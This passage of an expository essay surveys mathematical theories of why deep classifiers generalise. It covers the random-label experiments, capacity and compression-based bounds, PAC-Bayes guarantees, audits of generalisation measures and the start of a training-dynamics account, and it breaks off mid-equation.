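# Mathematical theories of how deep classifiers generalise and decide

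## What a deep classifier computes and what needs explaining

A deep classifier is a layered mathematical function that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort photographs by the kind of thing they show. A training procedure adjusts the function's numerical settings, often millions of them, until its answers match a collection of labelled examples, so nobody writes the sorting rules by hand. Theorists don't agree on why these classifiers also do very well on images outside that collection, or on how to describe the way a classifier reaches a particular answer. The mathematical theories in this field address one or both of these problems.

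The function takes its input as a list of numbers x (for an image, the colour values of the pixels) and passes it through a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Textbook chapters such as *Feedforward Neural Networks* call each number in a layer's output a unit, the number of layers the depth, and every layer except the last a hidden layer. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, write the whole chain as

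f(x; θ) = σ_L(W_L σ_{L−1}(W_{L−1} … σ_1(W_1 x) …)).

Each W is a table of adjustable numbers called weights, and θ stands for all the weights together. Most networks also add an adjustable constant, called a bias, at each unit. Each σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Without these functions, the chain would reduce to multiplication by a single table. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer of a classifier usually omits the ReLU and produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The classifier chooses the class with the highest logit.

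Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The usual one for classification, cross-entropy, turns the logits z into probabilities by the softmax formula p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and charges −log p_y for an example whose correct class is y. A confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats one step many times: find the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move a little the other way,

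θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇Loss(θ(t)),

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent.

A low training loss is useful only as a means to low error on new examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) lays out the standard framework for philosophers. In this framework, training examples and future examples come independently from the same unknown distribution. The training error is the fraction of training examples that the classifier gets wrong, and the true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. Researchers cannot compute the true error directly, so they estimate it with the test error, which is the error on labelled examples held back from training. The generalisation gap is the error on new examples minus the training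 error. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and random guessing on it gives an error of 90%.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter knows a network's architecture, data, task and learning rule, and can record every weight and gradient during training. They think a theory is hard to develop because networks are complex, not because anything about them is hidden. That seems right, but some of the puzzle remains even in a network with almost no complexity.

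### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a classifier with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5.

The classifier predicts class 1 when f is positive and class 0 otherwise. Two classes need only one score, f, which is the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 0. The weights come from a standard exercise that Kang works through in the lecture slides *Deep feedforward networks*. The −0.5 is an addition to the exercise that shifts its outputs of 0 and 1 to either side of zero.

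| x1, x2 | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | f | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

This is exclusive-or, which assigns class 1 when exactly one input is on. A network without a hidden layer cannot compute it. Such a network's score has the form w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, so its scores at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, as do its scores at (0, 1) and (1, 0). But exclusive-or requires the first sum to be zero or less and the second to be positive.

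The network also classifies every other point in the plane. Its score f depends only on the sum x1 + x2 and is positive exactly when the sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so class 1 occupies a diagonal band. A second network, g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) − 0.5, which equals |x1 − x2| − 0.5, has the same score as f at all four binary inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), though, f is 0.5 and g is −0.5, so the two networks assign different classes. If the four binary inputs were the training set, both networks would interpolate it, meaning that they fit every training example, and the data would give no reason to prefer either one. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it end up with f instead of g.

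### The random-label experiment

The same choice arises in real networks on a vast scale. Ten years ago, the conventional view was that networks generalise because of limits on the functions they can express, or because of the regularisers that engineers add to training to discourage complicated fits. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) challenged that view in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one, then trained standard networks with the same optimiser and settings as for the original labels and with explicit regularisers off. The networks fitted the random labels even though these had no relation to the images. The table gives the percentage of images each network got right.

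| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

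Training on the scrambled labels took only a small constant factor longer. As Zhang and colleagues corrupted a larger share of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily towards 90%. The networks could even fit images of pure random noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, roughly the same as guessing.

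On ImageNet with true labels, regularisers raised test accuracy from 59.80% with all of them off to 77.84% with all of them on. But 59.80% is still far above chance, and with two of the three regularisers on, the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. An exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was on. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisers are unlikely to be the fundamental reason why networks generalise.

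They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can match any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then places one ReLU threshold just below each. Each input along the line activates one more unit than the last, so one can choose the output weights in order, each setting the score of one input without changing the scores of earlier ones. For 50,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the size used in the experiment, this comes to 102,352 weights. The small Inception network had about sixteen times as many.

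### Why capacity cannot tell the two cases apart

Classical learning theory measures how flexible a class of functions is, its capacity, and derives guarantees from that. Rademacher complexity is one such measure. It attaches a random label σ_i, either +1 or −1, to each of the n training inputs and asks how well the best function h in the class can match them on average:

R = E_σ [ max over h of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i h(x_i) ].

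This formula does not use the true labels. If a function class can fit almost any random labels, R is close to its maximum of 1, and the resulting bound is trivial whether or not the true labels are meaningful.

The argument relies on uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, every function in the class simultaneously has a gap between training and test error below some ε, whatever distribution the examples come from. The small Inception network has a gap of about 90 percentage points on random labels, and the bound must cover that distribution too, so ε is at least about 0.9. On true labels the gap is only 14.25 points, but ε is the same because it depends on the class and the sample size, which haven't changed. The bound therefore guarantees only that the network trained on true labels does about as well as guessing.

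The exclusive-or network's architecture can produce all sixteen labellings of the four binary inputs. A straight line separates the classes in fourteen of them, and the other two are exclusive-or, which f computes, and its opposite, which −f computes. We cannot tell from the architecture's ability to fit all sixteen which labelling it was trained on, or how it will perform on anything outside its training data.

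Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why one cannot defend the classical picture by claiming that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express. If the reachable functions had low capacity, the gap between training error and true error would be small on random labels as well. The true error on random labels must be 90%, so the training error would have to be high, but it was zero.

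The classical theorems still hold, because they guarantee a small gap only for classes of low capacity, and large networks do not form one. Zhang and colleagues later drew a test from their experiment. A measure that takes the same value on natural and randomised data cannot be a good measure of generalisation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts the test and argues that some decades-old theory passes it, in particular bounds that grow with a solution's compressed size. The experiment therefore rules out explanations from capacity alone, but does not show that existing mathematics cannot explain generalisation.

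In a recent follow-up, *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) tested how memorising networks treat new images. They trained 20 convolutional networks from different random starting weights on each version of CIFAR-10. With true labels, the networks made similar predictions on test images. With random labels, they came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more. Zero training error had fixed their behaviour on the training set and very little beyond it, much as with f and g. The number of times a network had to see an image before memorising it fell as the training set grew, even though the extra images carried no information about that image's label. This shows that the networks were not simply memorising each image separately, but Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open.

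### Two separate questions

Understanding a network can mean explaining why the learned function is right on new inputs or explaining what the network computes on a given input, and the two are easily confused. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish opacity about how a model came to learn from opacity about what it learned, and connect the puzzle of generalisation more closely with the former. They leave open whether understanding a trained model requires solving that puzzle.

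Answering either question can leave the other unanswered. The formula for f fully describes what that network computes, but it does not determine whether class 1 is the correct answer at (0.5, 0.5), which depends on where new inputs come from and what their labels are. Similarly, a test on 10,000 images can establish that a network classifies 85.75% of them correctly without showing whether it recognises ships by their hulls or by the water around them. A theorem that guaranteed this accuracy in advance would not show that either.

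Gim argues in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* that many explanation methods make a network's computation more visible but leave the structure it has learned largely unresolved. For example, someone could follow every multiplication in an image classifier without understanding what the multiplications are for.

### What would count as an answer

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists seven requirements for a theory that predicts error on new inputs. The most basic is that the predicted error should fall as the training set grows, following the same trend as real test error, which is often a power law. Some bounds fail this requirement when training uses small batches, because they increase with the size of the training set, according to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis on such bounds.

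Predictions should also depend on how hard the data are. With the same network and number of examples, error is typically higher on CIFAR-10 than on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and higher still when the labels are corrupted. Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new examples. A network that interpolates the training data has zero training error and a true error of at least q, so the gap between the two is at least q however much data it gets. A theory that implies the gap must shrink to zero is therefore wrong about such a network.

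A generalisation bound may not apply to the network that is actually used. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) gave informative error bounds for networks with millions of parameters, an important advance at the time, but only for networks whose weights are drawn at random rather than fixed. In *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote that the available bounds were often either too loose to be informative or valid only for compressed networks. A guarantee for a compressed copy is useful, but anyone who deploys the original still needs an argument that the two behave alike.

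An explanation of a single decision can be tested in several ways, first for faithfulness, which is agreement with what the network computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. "The network answers 1 because the two inputs differ" is a plausible explanation of f, and it gives the right class at all four binary inputs. But it is unfaithful because it describes g. At (0.5, 0.5) the inputs are equal and f still answers 1. Large networks have no known formula this simple to check against, so researchers rely on indirect measures of faithfulness. These measures rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

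A good account should also predict what happens when someone intervenes on the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations to be causal and falsifiable, and interventions are the natural way to try to falsify one. Suppose we claim that the second hidden unit of f detects when both inputs are on and prevents the network from choosing class 1. Then, of the four inputs, forcing that unit to zero should change only the answer at (1, 1). When we do this, the score at (1, 1) rises from −0.5 to 1.5, the other three answers stay the same, and the network computes ordinary "or".

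The account should include its limits. The claim that f computes exclusive-or is true for binary inputs, and it stays true if each input differs from 0 or 1 by less than 0.25. Beyond that it can fail. At (0.3, 0.3), for example, f outputs class 1 even though both inputs are nearer to 0 than to 1. Simon and colleagues argue that theories of learning should also be explicit about where they break down.

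Finally, an account has to be short enough to use. The full record of a network's arithmetic on an input is already an accurate, causal and falsifiable explanation of its output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls this the straightforward explanation and acknowledges all three properties, but seeks a more compact explanation in terms of the features the network has learned. The record takes one line for f, but for the small Inception network it involves more than 1.6 million weights, and no one could learn from reading it why the network classified a photograph as a ship.

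## The case that simple solutions explain generalisation

A short description makes a network easier to understand, and some theorists think it also helps explain why the network is right on new inputs. Wilson makes this case most directly, arguing that a flexible model generalises if it is biased towards simple solutions, and that decades-old theorems already prove this.

Engineers often build assumptions into a model by ruling out some solutions. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it cannot learn a separate edge detector for each corner. Wilson prefers to keep every solution available but favour some over others, which he calls a soft inductive bias. One could start with a fully connected network and penalise departures from the convolutional pattern without forbidding them. In work that Wilson cites, a soft bias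 towards rotational symmetry did as well on molecules as a hard-coded symmetry, and soft biases did much better than hard ones on data that were only approximately symmetric.

### A polynomial that can fit anything

Wilson's running example is a polynomial with far more terms than the data seem to need,

f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x + w_2 x² + … + w_J x^J.

Fitting the model means minimising the misfit to the data plus a penalty Σ_j γ^j w_j², where γ is greater than 1. The penalty is heavier on high-order terms, so the fit uses them only where the low-order terms cannot fit the data.

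Suppose J is 150 and the data are two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Infinitely many of these polynomials pass through both. With γ = 10, the one with the smallest penalty has coefficients 0.9 on x, 0.09 on x², 0.009 on x³ and so on. At x = 0.5 its value is 0.47, close to the 0.5 of a straight line. With γ = 1, which penalises every order equally, the one with the smallest penalty has a coefficient of 1/150 on every term from x to x^150. Its value at x = 0.5 is only 0.007, and nearly all of its rise comes after x = 0.9. The two fits have the same number of coefficients and the same training error, so the difference between them comes only from the preference set by γ.

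Bishop's standard 2006 textbook reports that Bayesian model selection favours a polynomial of intermediate order. Wilson traces this result to an equal penalty on all coefficients. He compared three models on three regression problems of varying difficulty: a second-order polynomial, a 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of the term. The polynomial with the growing penalty matched or beat the other two on every problem and at every training set size.

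### Benign overfitting and double descent

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training data perfectly and still predicting well. Wilson's 150th-order polynomial behaves similarly, though theorists have often treated benign overfitting as peculiar to deep networks. The polynomial fits structured data with a sensible curve and can also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson also used a Gaussian process, an older method that places a probability distribution directly on functions, to reproduce the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly altered labels. The Gaussian process fitted every altered label and still predicted reasonably well, though its predictions got steadily worse as the share of altered labels grew.

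A preference for simple solutions does not by itself make overfitting harmless. Bartlett and colleagues studied cases in which a perfect fit splits into a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that absorbs the noise. In the linear regressions they analysed, the spikes are harmless only if the data vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. The simple part then predicts from the strong directions, and the noise spreads thinly over the weak ones. They also describe a kernel method with a fixed number of inputs in which benign overfitting cannot occur. So Wilson is right that benign overfitting is not special to deep networks, but any explanation of it needs an assumption about the data as well as one about the learner.

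Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets more parameters. The error peaks at about the size where the model can first fit every training example. Wilson points out that physicists described the pattern in 1989, and explains it with a linear model. Each feature in his example is the correct answer plus its own noise. When there are about as many features as examples, the few combinations that fit the data may need large weights, which amplify the noise in new examples. With many more features, many combinations fit exactly, and the one with the smallest weights uses all the features, so their noise averages out.

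To track this, Wilson uses effective dimensionality, N_eff = Σ_i λ_i / (λ_i + α), where λ_i measures how sharply the loss curves in direction i around the solution. Directions with λ_i well below α hardly count, so the sum is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. Effective dimensionality rises until the model can fit the training set and then falls, along with the test loss, both in the linear model and in a residual network (ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections) trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

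### Why VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail

The VC dimension of a class of two-way classifiers is the size d of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For n training examples, the VC bound on the generalisation gap is √(d log n / n), up to a constant factor. If a network can fit any labels on its training inputs, d is at least n, so the square root is at least √(log n). This exceeds 1 for any realistic training set, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1.

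If we classify points by the sign of a 150th-order polynomial, the VC dimension is 151 whatever the value of γ, because the penalty does not remove any polynomial from the class. Rademacher complexity also describes the whole class, so neither measure can reflect a preference among solutions. Structural risk minimisation, a method from classical theory, does weigh fit against complexity. Wilson replies that statisticians generally use it to choose a model of moderate size, whereas he wants to explain models that fit everything.

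### A bound that depends on the solution

The theorem Wilson relies on is the countable-hypothesis bound, and its proof is short. Fix a classifier h before seeing any data. Write R(h) for its true error and R̂(h) for its training error, which is an average of n independent outcomes, each 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading such an average can be:

Pr[R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t] ≤ exp(−2nt²).

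But training chooses h after seeing the data, and among many candidates some will look good by luck. The proof therefore has to cover all of them at once. Before seeing the data, give each candidate a positive share P(h), with the shares adding up to at most 1. Allow candidate h to break its bound with probability P(h)δ, by setting exp(−2nt²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for t. The probability that any candidate breaks its bound is then at most Σ_h P(h)δ, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

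R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

including whichever one the training produces. The candidates must form a list, possibly an infinite one. Networks on a computer meet this condition because their weights have finite precision.

P is called the prior, but the bound holds for any P fixed in advance, whether or not anyone believes it. A poor choice only makes the bound loose. P affects the bound only through the share it gives to the solution that training found, so adding a billion other candidates barely loosens it if their shares are small. This is how the bound avoids the problem with VC dimension.

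*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives the intuition for why short descriptions should get large shares. A seriously wrong classifier is unlikely to agree with many independent examples, and there are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them gives such a classifier that fits by luck. For example, a classifier with a true error of 10% gets 1,000 examples right with probability 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10^−46. There are about 10^30 descriptions of 100 bits, so the chance that any of them gives a classifier with a true error of at least 10% that still fits all the examples is below 10^−15.

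### From file size to error rate

To turn this into a calculation, let P(h) shrink by half for every extra bit needed to describe h. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces h. Nobody can compute it in general, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces the network is an upper limit. If the file has C bits, then

log(1/P(h)) ≤ C log 2 + 2 log C,

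where the small second term pays for stating how long the file is. Wilson's recipe is to train a network, measure its training error, compress it, and put the file size into the bound. The coding scheme must not depend on the training data, and if compression changes the network's answers, the training error must be that of the compressed version.

This calculation uses 60,000 training examples, the size of MNIST, and 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. A 1 kB file has 8,000 bits, which contribute 8,000 × 0.693 + 18 = 5,563 to the numerator, and log(1/δ) adds 3. Dividing the total by 120,000 gives 0.046, and the square root is about 0.22.

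| Size of the network's description | Bound on the generalisation gap |
|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 0.07 |
| 1 kB | 0.22 |
| 10 kB | 0.68 |
| 22 kB | 1.01 |
| 6.4 MB | 17.2 |

A network compressed to 1 kB with a training error of 2% thus has a true error of at most about 24%. At 10 kB the guarantee is weak, and at 22 kB there is none. The last row corresponds roughly to the small Inception network from the random-label experiment, which has 1.6 million weights of four bytes each. Any useful guarantee for such a network therefore depends on how far it can be compressed.

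The same arithmetic shows that the bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. A random choice among ten classes carries 3.3 bits, so a network that reproduces 60,000 random labels almost always needs a description of about 25 kB. Its gap bound is then above 1. If only some labels are noisy, the description still grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the bound levels off above zero, as it should for a network that interpolates noisy labels.

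### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single classifier with a distribution Q over classifiers, which may depend on the data. In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, attribute to McAllester, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n].

E_Q is the average over classifiers drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the average of log(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws, measures how far Q has moved from the prior. If Q puts all its probability on one classifier h, KL is log(1/P(h)), and the result is nearly the same as before. If 1,000 equally likely files all describe good networks, spreading Q evenly over them lowers KL by log 1,000, or about 10 bits, but the guarantee then covers only a network drawn at random from the thousand.

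Wilson uses these formulas to answer several common complaints. PAC-Bayes bounds can cover ordinary networks with fixed weights, because Q may put all its probability on a single point. The bounds also don't have to loosen as networks grow, because larger networks can compress to smaller files after training. He admits that it is still an open question why they do so. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) may offer a clue. It connects the overall size of a network's weights to the length of the shortest program for its task, and cites a related 2025 proof by Jacot that ties weight size to the size of a logic circuit. Since common training methods penalise large weights, results like these could explain where a preference for short programs comes from.

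The theorems show only that if a short network fits the data, it will very probably do well on new data. They do not explain why a short network can classify photographs of ships and frogs, or why training should find one. Wilson answers that real-world data and neural networks both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity. This is an empirical claim that no generalisation bound can establish.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines the ideal learner that Wilson appeals to. Solomonoff's 1964 scheme predicts with all computer programs at once and gives shorter programs exponentially more influence. Sterkenburg recalls the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable method can learn every computable sequence. Given any such method, one can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the method gives a probability of at most a half. The method never converges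 on that sequence, though a simple program generates it. So any learner we can run depends on assumptions that suit some data and not others. Wilson's bound still holds, but a preference for simplicity explains success only together with a claim about the data.

The choice of programming language also matters more than Wilson allows. Descriptions in two languages differ in length by at most the size of a translator between them. Wilson puts that size at kilobytes and calls it negligible beside terabytes of data, but the bound depends on the number of examples, not their size on disk. With 60,000 examples, lengthening the description from 1 kB to 3 kB raises the bound on the generalisation gap from 0.22 to 0.37.

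### The best published bounds

The tightest bound for image classifiers that Wilson cites is 16.6% error on CIFAR-10, which Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022. It applies to a network whose millions of weights they had compressed into a much smaller space. Two groups have since bounded the error of unmodified networks.

Bazinet and colleagues train a second, simpler network with its own error guarantee, then count how often it disagrees with the original network on unlabelled images. The original network's error is at most the simpler network's error plus the rate of disagreement. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an image the majority label of the closest training images in a network's last hidden layer. They divide the training images into five parts and train five networks, each without one part. On the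 omitted part, they measure how often the rule gives the wrong class and how often it disagrees with the network. They then use unlabelled test images to measure how often each of these networks disagrees with one trained on all five parts. The three rates, each with an allowance for chance, add up to a bound on the fully trained network's error.

| Source | What the bound covers | Data | Error at most | Main support |
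|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, cited by Wilson | Compressed network | CIFAR-10 | 16.6% | Compression |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Unmodified convolutional network | MNIST | 1.8% | Held-out data |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Unmodified ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 17.4% | Held-out data |
| Göring and colleagues | Unmodified ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | Held-out data |
| Göring and colleagues | Unmodified ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 44.6% | Held-out data |
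| Göring and colleagues | Nearest neighbours on features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model | CIFAR-10 | 1.4% | Held-out data |
| Göring and colleagues | Nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features | ImageNet | 23.1% | Held-out data |

The bounds of Bazinet and colleagues hold with 99% confidence and the others with 95%. The ResNet-18 that Bazinet and colleagues certified had a test error of 5.84%, far below its bound.

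The last column gives little reason to think that tight bounds support the simplicity explanation. Bazinet and colleagues got their best results from a stand-in trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest. A compressed stand-in gave only 35.1% for the ResNet-18. They had first trained that stand-in on half the training set, and the part they compressed was about 30 bytes and barely improved the network, so most of the guarantee comes from testing a partly trained network on data not used to train it.

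Testing a network on unseen data certifies its performance but does not explain it. With 10,000 labelled test images and a network fixed beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound on the true error only 1.2 percentage points above the test error. Göring and colleagues get closer to an explanation by intervening on the features. When they destroyed the grouping of classes there, training accuracy stayed at 100% but generalisation disappeared. They also use their three terms to locate double descent in the final linear layer rather than in the features beneath it. These findings concern what the features look like and do not involve description length.

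### The fragility audit

A measure that explains generalisation should change only when generalisation changes. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025, revised 2026) tested a range of measures by changing one training setting at a time and checking whether the measure and the test error changed together.

Zhang and Louis began with the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. Many researchers regard it as the best of the measures based on weight size. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 10^5 and fell as they added training data. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, it was around 0.1 and neither rose nor fell steadily. When they cut Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the norm started between 10^5 and 10^6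 and fell by four orders of magnitude as the data grew. The test error barely changed between the three settings.

A standard PAC-Bayes measure based on the weights was less sensitive to the optimiser but did not capture differences between datasets. Its values were nearly identical for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10 and improved more slowly there with extra data.

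Zhang and Louis also analysed the compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound's complexity term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, while the compressed network's training error was high and rose towards its test error. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because this training error is large, and that the bound measures how good the compression is more than it explains why the original network generalises.

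This last result is the one that matters for Wilson, because file size does not depend on the scale of the weights and so avoids the problem with path norms. He could fairly reply that a flat complexity term is no defect, since a fixed rule takes the same number of bits however many examples confirm it. But the original network fits its training data almost perfectly, so a bound whose value comes mostly from the errors of a less accurate copy does little to explain why the original generalises.

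### Replies and repairs

One reply to the audit is that optimisers affect which solution a network reaches, so a good measure should respond to them. Zhang and Louis agree when the predictions change, but they object to measures that change sharply when the predictions do not. They prove that this can happen. In networks with normalisation layers, raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay to match leaves the function at each step unchanged while the weights grow ever larger.

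Other researchers have repaired particular measures. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) addresses a symmetry of ReLU networks. In the exclusive-or network f, for example, multiplying the weights into the first hidden unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes no output. Such rescaling can, however, make a PAC-Bayes bound on the weights arbitrarily bad. Rouchouse and colleagues searched for the most favourable scaling, which typically cut the KL term to a quarter and halved the bound. This made some worthless bounds informative. The repair removes one artefact, but nobody has shown that the improved bound can distinguish MNIST from CIFAR-10.

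One bound did pass the audit's tests. It comes from earlier work by Valle-Pérez and Louis and concerns functions instead of weights. It depends mainly on the marginal likelihood, P_fit, which is the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. In the PAC-Bayes formula, KL(Q‖P) equals log(1/P_fit) when Q is the prior P restricted to the functions that fit the data, so the bound falls as P_fit rises. The bound is therefore low for easy data, which many functions with high prior probability fit, and high for random labels, which hardly any such functions fit. On two-class versions of the three datasets, the bound ranked them correctly, stayed close to the actual error and tracked how quickly each error fell with more data. It also rose smoothly as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels.

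The bound's success on the optimiser tests is less impressive, because the optimiser does not appear in it. For the same reason, it cannot account for feature learning, in which training reshapes the hidden layers to suit the task. Zhang and Louis estimate the marginal likelihood with a Gaussian process that approximates a very wide network, whose features stay fixed at their random initial values. The bound also applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data, not to the deployed network. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and treat the bound as a benchmark for other measures. It supports the view that a preference present before training accounts for much of the difference between easy and hard data, but it cannot show what training adds.

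### Does compression imply generalisation?

It is a theorem that a network with a short enough description and a low training error will very probably do well on new data. The converse is false, because a network that nobody can compress may still generalise. This matters in practice because good compressions are hard to find. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports the best bounds so far for billion-parameter language models, and describes finding good enough compression at scale as an open problem. Larger networks may learn simpler functions, but this gets harder to demonstrate as they grow.

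Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, feed the training data to the learner in 40 blocks and use the network trained on the earlier blocks to predict the labels in the next one. The prequential regret is the total loss on these predictions minus the final network's loss on the same labels. Under an assumption about how closely the network fits its data, the average regret is at least the expected description length of the trained weights, so it gives an upper bound on that length without compressing the weights. Across 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error.

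The correlation is strong, but it is weaker evidence for compression than it looks. Each block tests a network on examples it has not yet seen, so the regret is close to a running total of generalisation gaps on smaller training sets. The regret would probably track the final gap even if compression were not the cause.

The formal guarantee that Yang and colleagues derive does not help either, because it permits a test error of 100% even when the regret is zero. Their proof has to allow for all N ways of dividing the examples into a training and a test set, so it excludes only outcomes with a probability below δ/(2N). A classifier that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example has a probability of 1/N of arising from a random division, which is above this threshold.

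### What a bound leaves out about a single decision

All these guarantees concern an average over inputs. A bound of 12.4% on CIFAR-10 does not identify which images the network gets wrong, and it would also hold for a network that got a different set wrong. For example, the ResNet-18 of Bazinet and colleagues had a test error of 5.84%, and its compressed stand-in had one of 14.95%. The two therefore give different answers on at least 9% of the test images, yet both have valid guarantees.

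Compressing a network into a small file does not explain its decisions. The bound depends only on the file's size in bits, and 1 kB of compressed weights can be as hard to interpret as the same weights uncompressed.

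## The case that training dynamics explain what is learned

Simon and colleagues study the training process to explain why it finds a network that generalises, which error bounds do not explain. They call their programme learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that calculate how forces move objects. In training, gradients move the weights. If theorists could calculate the weights' path closely enough, they could predict the loss during training, the hidden representations and the final weights.

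A generalisation bound must hold for every case its assumptions allow. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of what typically happens, even without a guarantee, because an experiment can refute them. An upper bound of 24% on the error is compatible with any true error from 0% to 24%, whereas a prediction of 5% is wrong if the measured error is 8%. They also argue that the classical guarantees suit simple models with convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one. Deep networks, they add, do better than those guarantees can explain.

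They think it likely that deep learning favours simple functions and compresses its data, much as Wilson holds, but they regard both claims as incomplete until someone shows how gradient descent produces these effects. They expect the explanation to depend on particular properties of networks and natural data, and accept that it will fail in many small or handcrafted cases. The drawback is that an average-case theory cannot be used to certify a particular network.

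### A network that learns one mode at a time

The programme's standard example is the deep linear network, which has no nonlinear functions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied one with a single hidden layer, y = W2 W1 x. This network can compute only what a single weight matrix could, but its training is nonlinear because gradient descent adjusts two matrices that are multiplied together.

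If the inputs are whitened (rescaled so that their components are uncorrelated and vary equally) and the loss is squared error, the data affect training only through the table of correlations between inputs and targets. The singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output and has a strength s. In photographs, for example, a strong mode might link a large area of blue to the scores for ships and aeroplanes.

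Saxe and colleagues chose initial weights that line up with the modes, so that the modes do not interact. For one mode, let a be the weight from the input pattern into the hidden layer and b the weight from there to the output pattern. The network has learned the mode to strength u = ab, and the error is ½(s − ab)². For very small steps, gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

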